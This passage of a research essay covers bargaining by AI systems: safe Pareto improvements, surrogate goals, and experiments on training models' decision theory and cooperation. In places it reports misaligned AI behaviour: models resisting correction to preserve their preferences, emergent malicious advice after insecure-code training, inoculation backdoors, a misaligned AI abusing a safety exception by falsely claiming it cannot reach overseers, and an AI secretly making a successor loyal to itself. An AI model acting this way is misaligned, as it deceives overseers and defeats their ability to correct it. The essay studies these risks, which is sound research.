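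Alice's demand stays at 60 whether or not Bob takes part in the SPI. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence, and it means Bob can be sure that taking part won't raise her demand. But Alice lacks foreknowledge independence, which would require her to demand the same amount as if she had known in advance that Bob wouldn't take part. With that knowledge, she would have demanded less. If Bob has also committed and doesn't use SPIs, they will end up in a real conflict that they would have avoided if Alice had never heard of SPIs.

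DiGiovanni says some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but that the precise argument for it is unclear. The example gives one reason to want it, at least while some agents don't use SPIs. The problem arises from Alice's mistaken expectation, and an early developer could easily make the same mistake about its rivals.

Foreknowledge independence would make the order of decisions matter for surrogate goals. Suppose a company trains its AI to bargain this year and plans to give it a surrogate goal next year. The company knows that future threats will be aimed at something it doesn't care about, so it can train the AI to be very stubborn. A rival that sees this may refuse to redirect its threats, because redirecting them would reward the company for raising its demands.

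If the AI receives the surrogate goal first and then chooses its own demands, it has a reason to be careful, because it would hate for the threat to be carried out. Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed SPIs with Vincent Conitzer in 2022, has argued that agents should adopt surrogate goals before deciding on other commitments. In his example, someone will hand their resources to an AI in 20 years. It would be a problem if knowing that the AI would use surrogate goals changed many of that person's decisions in the meantime.

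This could make it harder to keep the option open. Developers may not be able to wait for a wiser AI to add surrogate goals if every bargaining decision made before then makes others less willing to respond to those goals. They might have to add the goals early or leave more bargaining decisions to later systems. DiGiovanni doesn't claim to know that the order matters this much, but treats it as a question to settle soon because the answer would affect what companies should do now.

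### Oesterheld's gap

Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the argument for SPIs. Suppose Alice expects a payoff of 40 if she instructs her delegate to bargain over the real dispute, and 45 if she uses an SPI and instructs it to bargain over a modified dispute. The SPI guarantees that the second instruction is at least as good as the first. But she might expect 50 from another instruction, such as to ignore most threats. The guarantee gives her no reason to choose the SPI over that.

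DiGiovanni and his co-authors try to close the gap by applying the transformation to every program an agent might choose. If Alice would have told her delegate to ignore most threats, she can instead submit a version of that program that renegotiates. The SPI can then improve on her original choice even if that choice isn't a standard default. She might still expect others to treat her worse for renegotiating, which is why the conditions on agents' beliefs matter so much.

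One of Oesterheld's suggestions is to split the decision, so that an agent first settles whether to adopt a surrogate goal and later considers its other commitments. This order helps because the agent already has the surrogate goal when it chooses those commitments.

### When an early rule blocks a later choice

Agents might be unable to use an SPI even when they have every reason to. Alice's program in the doomsday example demands 50% "no matter what". If she irrevocably installs it before she thinks of renegotiation, she can't add the fallback.

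Sensible safety rules could have the same effect. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the AI would have to keep bargaining without one. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly check with people, and believes this would add very little risk.

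That may be too optimistic. A misaligned AI could misuse the exception by claiming that it can't reach anyone or by presenting some other change to its values as a surrogate goal. Developers might do better to approve a particular surrogate goal in advance. They could also let the AI adopt a concession-equivalent policy, which changes how it responds to threats without changing its values. Either approach would keep much of the option open without giving the AI a general right to rewrite its goals.

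The example also depends on a disaster that removes every overseer but leaves the AI able to bargain, which is unlikely with today's systems. Hasty commitments seem a more realistic danger. A company might publish a rule that its agents never reopen a failed negotiation, simply because this sounds firm, and its agents could then not use renegotiation.

DiGiovanni hopes to collect such scenarios and turn them into a short checklist of risk factors for AIs and their overseers. Companies could also add good explanations of SPIs to their training data. He accepts that a checklist may be of little use if most of the danger comes from commitment races, which are hard to influence. A researcher who has long studied SPIs asked him for a list of concrete situations where SPIs would help. Such a list would make the whole programme easier to judge, because most current examples are deliberately simple.

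The Center also plans to test whether current models make the mistakes it fears. A model might recommend an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, answer incorrectly when asked whether an arrangement is an SPI, or be much too confident about questions on which experts disagree. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how he would run them and which failures he considers unambiguous.

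The focus on clear mistakes partly reflects advice from a February 2026 workshop, where people from outside the Center on Long-Term Risk stressed the need to look for unambiguously bad behaviour. The focus also limits the harm the Center might do, since correcting an obvious error is less likely to have unwanted side effects than reshaping how a model bargains in general. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* reported progress on the tests, the theory and a benchmark, but said that the team's very limited capacity was holding the work back. The Center ran a four-week online course in August to find more people. It says its plans for 2027 may change as experts comment on them.

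### Can people delegate questions they can't answer?

Keeping options open helps only if someone later chooses well among them. DiGiovanni wants to leave many less urgent questions to AI research assistants, including how an AI's attitude to decision theory affects its willingness to use SPIs. This plan raises an older disagreement between Wei Dai and Yudkowsky about whether people can delegate philosophy.

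Wei Dai's fear that an AI would do philosophy badly is closely related to Yudkowsky's doubt about handing philosophy over to AI at all. If people can't say what makes a philosophical answer correct, they will also struggle to tell whether an AI is good at philosophy or merely persuasive.

Language models weaken one part of Yudkowsky's argument. Whoever wrote his imaginary free-will program would have needed to know what to put in it. A model learns from examples, so it might learn to reason well about philosophy without anyone being able to describe the method, much as students do. But developers still have to choose the examples and decide which answers to reward. If they reward arguments that sound right, the model may learn to produce arguments that merely sound right, as Wei Dai fears.

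Much of the research on SPIs is easier to check than work on free will. Whether a given transformation fits the definition of an SPI has a definite answer. People can verify a proof about when agents will renegotiate, and they can recognise a flaw once someone has found it, as Finnveden did with the published algorithm. Yudkowsky's doubt applies more strongly to questions such as whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. Researchers are still looking for the right definitions on these questions, and an AI could offer an elegant definition that leaves out the most important case.

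In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, though they helped with some tasks. He called this evidence anecdotal and expected that the range of tasks they could help with might soon grow quickly. His report is a reason not to delegate the whole subject to models yet, but it is little evidence of how they will perform in a year or two.

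The Center is therefore building a benchmark to track which tasks it can trust models to do. One task is to find places in a complex document where the author has confused different ideas of what an agent "would have done" without an SPI. Another is to reproduce results that the Center hasn't published, so that a model can't repeat an answer from its training data. Models would also have to prove results, help judge other researchers' work, and separate important objections from ones that only look plausible. For now, the Center plans to keep the benchmark to itself rather than offer it to companies for training, because better conceptual reasoning could also have harmful uses.

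DiGiovanni expects two main obstacles to delegation even as models improve. People may not be able to tell quickly which answers to trust, and the assistants may lack the data and tools they need for this subject. His team plans to collect arguments that seem compelling but contain subtle errors, and to write down clear questions and standards for judging the answers. It wants to focus on preparations that better models won't soon make unnecessary. He is less worried that a misaligned assistant would sabotage the research, since an SPI should serve that assistant's goals too, though he doesn't rule it out.

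A sceptic can fairly ask why people should do any of the theory now if AI assistants may soon do it much faster. DiGiovanni suggests working first on the questions that affect which options early developers might close off, and leaving most others until later. If assistants could settle even the urgent questions within a few months, people would have less reason to work on the theory today and more reason to postpone irreversible bargaining commitments until the assistants had finished. However, companies in a close race might refuse to wait even that long.

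## Whether training can change how today's models reason about bargaining

Training can influence how later AIs bargain only if it changes how a model reasons about conflict and the change carries over to disputes unlike those it trained on. An experiment from August 2026 suggests that both can happen, even by accident. Researchers trained Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Afterwards, Kimi was more likely to say that causal decision theory is correct, even in abstract discussion.

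The researchers wrote 32 short games in which the other player was always the same model reading the same text. In one, two stalls sell the same goods at a fair, and each must hold its price or slash it. In another, the model writes a haiku, and its score depends only on whether its haiku and its copy's mention a river. The researchers avoided words such as "cooperate", "defect" and "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognised the games.

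### Why the training favours defection

At each step of training, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers graded each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made an answer more likely if its grade was above the group's average and less likely if it was below.

Suppose a share *p* of a large group cooperates, with the payoffs in the earlier table. A cooperating answer gains 1 against a cooperator and loses 1 against a defector, so it earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average. A defecting answer gains 2 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, so it earns 2*p* on average. The group average is *p*(2*p* − 1) + (1 − *p*)2*p* = *p*. Cooperating answers therefore earn 1 − *p* less than the group average, and defecting answers earn *p* more. If 90% of the group cooperates, cooperating answers earn 0.8, defecting answers earn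 1.8, and the group average is 0.9.

Whenever Kimi sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, training lowers *p*, the probability that it cooperates, until it always defects and scores zero. One defection among 16 answers is enough to start this decline, because the defector scores 2 points and each cooperator only about 0.87. Kimi's average score equals *p*, so it would score highest by always cooperating.

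The grading rule takes the other answers as given, just as a CDT agent does with a copy's choice. An EDT agent would ask how well all the copies do if they choose as it does, but the grades don't reward that reasoning. Crediting each answer with both players' points would have pushed Kimi the other way, because cooperating would then have earned 1 + *p* and defecting only *p*.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied a related problem for agents that learn by estimating what each action earns. They considered settings where the reward may also depend on the agent's policy, for example because a predictor has studied it, and proved that such an agent, if it explores enough, can settle only on policies characteristic of CDT. The theorem doesn't cover Kimi, whose training adjusted its behaviour directly without estimating a value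 for each action. But both kinds of agent learn by comparing actions while their overall policy hardly changes, so they never see what a different policy would have earned.

### What Kimi learned

Before training, Kimi reasoned in the market-stall game that its copy would make the same choice it did, and it held its price. After 70 training steps, it still noticed that a copy ran the other stall, but it reasoned that slashing its price was better whatever the other stall did.

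Training changed Kimi's answers outside the games too. The researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. They also used a benchmark that Caspar Oesterheld and others published in 2024, which includes 130 questions about a model's own attitudes. Each answer counts as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from EDT only to CDT only and 2 had moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT.

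Only three of those 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against a copy. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, and the rest were stag hunts (games in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate) or abstract questions. The researchers seem to have counted one answer per question, so chance may explain some of the switches. But chance should produce switches in both directions, and would produce a split this lopsided towards CDT only about five times in a million. The switches don't reflect lost knowledge of decision theory either, since Kimi still answered just under 90% of the benchmark's factual questions correctly.

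Training gave Kimi a disposition that shows in unfamiliar situations, but a single word in the question can override it. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, where most users favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi said no every time, before and after training. It seemed to reason its way to agreeing with the forum.

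The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with as few resources as possible. They think it very unlikely that any company will train a commercial model in games that so closely resemble the prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself. Ordinary training with many agents might push models in the same direction, more weakly and less consistently but for far longer. The researchers have no good estimate of how large that effect would be, and a company might easily cancel it by training for the attitudes it wants.

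### Might LDT defect too?

One reader of the experiment, who generally prefers LDT, thought that theories of this kind probably ought to recommend defection in Kimi's games. A possible reason is that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same prompt even though they have the same probability of cooperating.

In that case, EDT's recommendation depends on what Kimi believes about how often it cooperates. Suppose Kimi considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If it cooperates, it should raise its estimate of the chance that its copy will cooperate from one half to two thirds, so cooperating is worth 2/3 − 1/3, or one third of a point. If it defects, it should lower that estimate to one third, so defecting is worth 2 × 1/3, or two thirds of a point. EDT therefore recommends defecting. But if Kimi knows that it either always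 cooperates or always defects, and doesn't know which, EDT recommends cooperating, because Kimi's choice then reveals what its copy will choose.

An LDT agent might instead ask which policy it would want every copy to follow. With the payoffs in the earlier table, that policy is to always cooperate. But in some of the 32 games, including the haiku game, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2. If every copy cooperates with probability *p* in those games, each earns 9*p* − 8*p*² points on average. This is highest when *p* is 9/16, which gives each copy about 2.5 points, compared with 1 if all of them always cooperate. An LDT agent that could randomise would therefore defect nearly half the time in those games, so the reader was at least partly right.

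Even so, Kimi didn't have to conclude from these games that CDT is correct. The same reader suggested that it did so because the argument from CDT to defection is simpler than any argument from LDT, and because people generally associate CDT with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas.

To gauge how serious the problem is, the researchers propose a contest in which one team tries to make a model favour CDT through realistic training and another tries to prevent it. The defenders could teach the model to follow whatever policy it would want all its copies to follow. With a temptation of 2 points, the model would always cooperate, so there would be no defections for training to reinforce. But if the attackers raised the temptation to 4 points, the best shared policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time, and training could reinforce the defections in the other 25%. The 10-point games in the original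 experiment already have this weakness. The defenders might respond by giving the model an external source of random numbers, so that it can randomise without learning to do so internally.

### How narrow training spreads

Narrow training can have even stranger effects than games about market stalls changing a model's views on philosophy. In work listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. Some of the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, giving malicious advice or claiming that AI should enslave people. In the worst cases, up to half of the answers were misaligned. The effect went away when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

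What a model learns from an action therefore seems to depend partly on the apparent reason for it. Developers can use this through a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it before anyone uses the model. In a simple test by Daniel Tan and colleagues, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

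A developer could likewise tell a model to reason by CDT while it trains against other agents, so that training links its defections to the instruction. The Kimi researchers warn that this could backfire by causing more defections for training to reinforce. Inoculation can also leave a backdoor. Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that prompts similar to the training instruction could still bring out the unwanted trait, although a modified version of the method greatly reduced this. A backdoor would matter more in bargaining than in most uses, because a counterpart who found the right words might make the model easier to threaten.

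### Do capable models agree because they reason well?

The first results from the 2024 benchmark suggested that more capable models favoured EDT more. Those models are long out of date, and a question that offers only EDT and CDT can't show a preference for anything else. Kimi's answers against CDT mostly favoured functional or updateless decision theory. The researchers also asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct theory 100 times each, and both chose functional decision theory every time.

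Someone who expects superintelligences to correct their own decision theories might be encouraged that two leading models already agree on a question that has divided philosophers since 1969. Their agreement could mean that careful reasoning leads to one answer.

Shared training data is at least as good an explanation. Supporters of functional decision theory have defended it at length on public websites, and companies train their models on large amounts of public text. A hundred identical answers from a model show that it has a settled response, but they don't count as a hundred independent judgements. Unanimity is also a little suspicious on a question this contested, because a careful reasoner who weighed the arguments afresh each time would probably waver sometimes. Kimi's case also suggests learned associations, since seventy steps of training on games changed its stated view without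 giving it any new argument about decision theory, and a mention of LessWrong brought the old view back.

The models may still have reasoned well, because people can also hold a view for good reasons and be talked out of it by bad ones. A better test would be to train a model on text that leaves out the debate over Newcomb's problem, then see which decision theory it arrives at when it works through the cases itself.

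Models' behaviour in games also suggests that capability doesn't make them alike in every respect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 leading models from seven developers on 38 games. The models became similar in how rationally they compete, but their willingness to cooperate still varied between developers and between generations. Competitive games often have a best strategy that any strong reasoner can find. When cooperation is possible, as in bargaining over a surplus, there are often several reasonable ways to play, so each developer's training choices can matter more.

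### Giving a model a surrogate goal

Kimi's attitude changed as a side effect of work by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026). In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, they aimed to make a model respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an equally costly threat against its user.

They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener might offer to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A model with the right surrogate goal should be as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as it originally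 was to the ordinary one, and should still ignore the pointless one.

Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

- The simplest was a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Another was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. Here the examples paired surrogate threats with answers that a model had given to the matching ordinary threats.
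- A third used scaffolding, ordinary program code that calls the model three times. The first call checks for a surrogate threat, the second rewrites it as the matching ordinary threat, and the third answers the rewritten version without having seen the original.
- The last was the same scaffolding with a model specially fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often the model gave in, then measured the squared difference between the two rates. They corrected this measure for chance so that random variation wouldn't look like failure. Even if a model has a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, the rates from two sets of 20 runs will typically differ by about 16 percentage points.

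They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. A model that had really come to care about burnt money might behave differently in these too, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The table shows how the main methods performed.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
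|---|---|---|
| **Prompt, answering at once** | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10% |
| **Prompt, reasoning step by step** | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5% |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9% |
| **Three-step scaffolding** | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The simple prompt also had side effects on other tasks, which varied by model. Claude 3 Opus scored much worse on some standard tests, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 did as well as before. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on those scores.

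The researchers favour the scaffolding, but its success is little evidence of whether training can change how a model reasons, because the scaffolding leaves the model itself unchanged. If the first two calls work, the third receives an ordinary threat and so gives the usual response. Leaving the model unchanged might help with credibility, since the added code is short enough to inspect, although a counterpart would still need proof that the agent was running it.

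The fine-tuning is more relevant. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios, and it learned to apply the rule to threats it hadn't seen in the other 32. But all the surrogate threats were about burning money, and the model only had to decide whether to give in. GPT-3.5 was also already old when they trained it in April 2024. With the scaffolding, it produced valid results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because it often refused to rewrite the threat.

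In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions to get sensible, varied behaviour before they could test anything. A surrogate goal only copies an agent's existing responses to threats, so an agent that handles ordinary threats badly will also handle surrogate threats badly.

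None of the scenarios included a threatener who could choose between the two threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat. Such a test could also show whether threateners switch to the harmless threat, which is the purpose of a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals are also harder to apply in more complicated disputes. For example, if a business could answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own, it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

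### Training models to cooperate

Developers might also try to train cooperation directly. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns to increase its own reward. They trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on three repeated games. All the models became greedy, including some that had started out fairly cooperative.

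One of the games, Trust-and-Split, is a simple form of bargaining. Two players divide ten coins each round. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then claim coins at the same time. If their claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Over many rounds, both players do best if whoever values the coins more takes all of them, which earns each an average of 50 points a round. If both always claim all ten, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points. After ordinary training, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all ten coins.

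Rewarding agents for the total score made them cooperate almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents could then exploit them. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which encourages actions that help the other player when the agent's recent results have been better than expected, and discourages such actions when its results have been worse. Agents trained this way punish a greedy player and go back to cooperating when the other player does.

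| Agent in Trust-and-Split | Points per round against its own kind | Points per round against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Trained on the total score** | 49.9 | 17.5 (the greedy agent gets 50.6) |
| **Trained with Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 (the greedy agent gets 30.0) |

The researchers then trained new agents to win as much as they could from a fixed opponent. The agent facing GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, began to profit after about 50 steps, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. The agent facing an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more.

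People who want to prevent conflict might hope to instil this kind of disposition, since it rewards cooperation without inviting exploitation, but training doesn't yet produce it reliably. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1. Piche and colleagues tested each agent only in the game it had trained on, so they showed that its habits work against unfamiliar opponents but not that they carry over to unfamiliar games.

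### Does cooperation carry over?

Most evidence on carry-over comes from models that developers trained for other purposes. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three training stages in each of seven families of small open models. Models at the first stage had learned only to predict text, those at the second had also learned from example answers, and those at the third had been trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven kinds of game for 200 rounds.

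Training made the models less cooperative in long games. In one game, each player can give something up to benefit two others. When the benefit was largest and the models could see the last 40 rounds, the first-stage models did this 54% of the time, the second-stage models 16% and the third-stage models 12%. Seeing more past rounds also reduced cooperation more after training. When models saw 40 past rounds instead of 2, cooperation across six of the games fell by about 1 percentage point at the first stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third. The researchers suggest that after one defection a partner may stop cooperating, and that neither player then readily starts again.

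A test of single decisions could have given the opposite impression. In a game where players contribute to a shared pool, third-stage models contributed nearly 9 percentage points more often than second-stage models in a one-off choice, but slightly less often over 200 rounds. In another game, where one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for everyone, third-stage models volunteered about 3 points more often in a one-off choice but about 7 points less often in repeated play. A company that checks whether its model makes fair one-off offers may therefore learn little about how the model behaves in a long negotiation that has already gone badly once.

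The models also kept reacting to past behaviour when it could no longer matter. Liu and colleagues told some of them that the current round of the shared-pool game was the last, so keeping their contribution was certain to earn them more. Seeing the record of earlier rounds still lowered contributions by an average of 16 points at the second stage and 12 at the third, although the effect varied widely between families. This looks more like a habit of responding to how others have behaved than a calculation about future rewards. Such a habit could help deter exploitation, but it could also prolong a dispute that both sides would gain by dropping.

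Cooperation may not be a single trait inside a model. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that affects choices in the prisoner's dilemma. Strengthening it made cooperation steadily more likely in that game. In a stag hunt, it made the model more likely to hunt hare, the safe choice that needs no partner. In Bach or Stravinsky, where two friends want to meet but prefer different concerts, it had almost no effect except at extreme settings. These results came from adjusting the model's internal activity directly, not from training, but training that strengthened the same pattern could make an AI more generous in one kind of dispute and less willing to rely on a partner in another.

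## Whether a trained disposition would last

Developers can change how today's models reason about bargaining, but the change matters only if it lasts until an AI makes decisions that are hard to undo. Before then, it must survive further training, the AI's own scrutiny of its habits, and replacement by successors the AI may help build. Most experiments on persistence concern other traits, such as liking owls or giving malicious advice, so they apply to bargaining only by analogy. Theoretical work is more informative about which dispositions would survive an agent's scrutiny.

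### Why an agent would keep its goals but not its tactics

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made much the same argument. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how an agent evaluates its future.

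Their example is a chess-playing AI that finds a bug in its interface. By exploiting the bug, it can rewrite its goal so that every situation counts as a complete success. Suppose it wins 60% of its games now and would win only 5% after the change, because it would stop trying. If it values each game 10% less than the one before, winning every game would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or 10. Its two options then have these values:

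| How the AI evaluates its future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **By the goal it will have then** | 6 | 10 |
| **By the goal it has now** | 6 | 0.5 |

An AI rewrites itself if it judges the change by the goal it would have afterwards, but not if it judges by its present goal. An AI that doesn't realise a rewrite would change its behaviour may also damage itself by accident, because it sees no difference between the options. Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal, it makes only changes that are harmless by that goal. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also relied on the assumption that an agent changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so.

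This reasoning doesn't apply to tactics. Suppose an AI that wants as many resources as possible has learned to open by demanding 70 units out of 100. It gets them half the time and otherwise gets nothing, so it earns 35 on average. If it works out that demanding 55 would succeed 90% of the time, for an average of 49.5, it will change its habit, because the change serves its goal and gives up nothing it cares about.

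Bargaining can also give an agent a reason to change its goals. The theorem assumes that an agent's observations depend on its outward actions and not on how it has modified itself. A counterpart that can inspect the agent breaks this assumption, because it may respond to the agent's goals. In Chicken, a driver who can prove that she now prefers crashing to swerving will make a sensible opponent swerve. A peaceable AI might therefore have reason to make itself spiteful before a negotiation. But an AI that can prove such a change can perhaps also prove an ordinary commitment, which would give it the same advantage without changing its goals.

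Today's language models fit the theory poorly, since they have no single explicit goal and can't foresee exactly what a change to their weights would do. In several experiments, however, language models have acted to preserve their preferences under training.

Companies have good reason to prevent an AI from preserving its own dispositions. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose designers gave it the wrong goal will resist their attempts to correct it. If a company manages to build an AI that accepts correction, the company will decide how long that AI's dispositions last.

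### Which bargaining dispositions are goals?

Spite should last if an AI values harming others as an end in itself, because the AI would have a reason to preserve it. Without spite, its future self would do less of what it now wants. If an AI harms competitors only as a tactic, because its overseers keep whichever system scores highest, it should stop once relative scores no longer matter. Overseers may be unable to tell the two AIs apart during training, because both harm their competitors.

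A habit of opening with high demands is nearly always a tactic. A more capable AI will keep it only if the tactic works, the AI never examines it, or the AI has already bound itself to it.

An AI might value fairness for its own sake or only for its effects. Suppose a stranger offers an AI 20 units out of 100, nobody else will learn the outcome, and the two will never meet again. An AI that values fairness for its own sake may refuse and feel that it has lost nothing important. One that insists on fair splits because they usually prevent disputes will take the 20. Even an AI that values fairness for its own sake may change its mind about what fairness requires. It might start with the Nash solution and later find the argument for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution more convincing, so its concern for fairness would last while its demands changed.

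A surrogate goal should last if the AI really holds it. Alice's successor hates the platinum sphere about as much as the loss of the data centre, so it gains nothing by dropping that aversion. If it did, threats would shift back to the data centre, and its future self would no longer try to prevent spheres. The successor still has the same reason Alice had to deflect threats, so it might add a surrogate goal of its own. This wouldn't harm Alice, provided she doesn't care about the new target either.

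An AI can also treat surrogate threats like real ones as a matter of policy, without caring about the sphere. It will then keep the policy while it expects to benefit, and drop it if it concludes that rivals bargain harder against agents that use it. The scaffolding that Oesterheld and colleagues tested is separate code, not a goal or tactic of the model, so it lasts as long as somebody keeps running it.

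Someone who wants a lasting effect therefore has to shape what an AI values or teach it a tactic that a cleverer AI would still choose. The sceptic's other objection applies to tactics, since an AI clever enough to recognise a good one may be clever enough to find it unaided. Teaching a tactic therefore helps mainly if the AI has to act before it has had time to think. Shaping values avoids this objection, but it has to work before the AI starts defending the values it already has.

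### Reaching a model before it guards its goals

The 2022 proposal by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni to make misaligned AIs less spiteful depends on this timing. If developers stop rewarding systems for beating each other while their goals are still forming, a system that later guards its goals may not have spite among them. The researchers think this could matter even when a company trains an AI alone, because the AI will probably still encounter "virtual" agents during training. They also suggest rewarding considerate behaviour and punishing antisocial behaviour early on, in the hope that some of the effect lasts.

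Nobody knows when a language model's goals settle, if they do. The earliest opportunity to shape them is pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI at this stage affects how a model later behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For some models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic news stories, research papers and fiction in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. Others were trained on similar documents in which the AI behaves badly.

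The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one hypothetical question, the model was designing its own successor and could either give it the goals the developers had specified or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

| What the model read about AI | Questions matched by synthetic documents | Questions without matching documents |
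|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary web text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Web text with most discussion of AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Ordinary text plus stories of bad behaviour** | 51% | 40% |
| **Ordinary text plus stories of good behaviour** | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same further training, which included millions of example conversations and about 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model first trained on stories of good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. This is good evidence that the disposition lasts, because the shared training included many safety examples.

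The harmful stories had a less durable effect. After further training, the model given them throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to target in later training. The harmful stories did have a lasting effect in some versions where the researchers added them only towards the end.

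Good stories also worked when they were introduced late in pretraining. In one comparison after further training, models trained on the stories throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models trained on them only during an extra stage at the end, with about a tenth as many synthetic documents. A developer could therefore add such text to an existing model's training without starting again. The text lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

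A developer could adapt the method to bargaining by writing stories in which AIs look for a fallback before they make a threat. It is less clear whether the effect would survive the training that companies now use. Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is standard at leading companies, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones. Their questions also measure which of two options a model picks, and it may act differently in a long negotiation. The stories about AIs behaving well also didn't protect models against the kind of narrow training that makes them broadly malicious.

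### How much later training it takes to displace a disposition

A few thousand training examples can be enough to change how a model behaves outside the task it was trained on. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 0% to 20% in OpenAI's GPT-4o and reached about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, but barely changed in weaker models.

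These results are evidence against a trained disposition lasting, since OpenAI had trained both models extensively to behave well and training on one narrow task partly displaced that behaviour. They also give no reason to expect dispositions to last better in more capable models. Training a model to win negotiations for a company's customers might likewise change how it bargains in other kinds of disputes.

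The malicious disposition was fragile too. Betley and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that a smaller number of harmless examples notably reduced it, even when those examples came from a different narrow task. Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the training examples to cause the disposition. If bargaining dispositions behave the same way, a developer could protect one by mixing some examples of it into later training. The developer would have to keep doing this, because a single round of training early in a model's life probably wouldn't be enough.

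What a model absorbs in pretraining, from its first huge body of text, seems more likely to last than what developers add afterwards in small amounts. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, which found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. The effect appears to grow with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data. The Kimi experiment fits the idea that later additions are fragile, since seventy steps of training on games were enough to change the model's stated view of decision theory.

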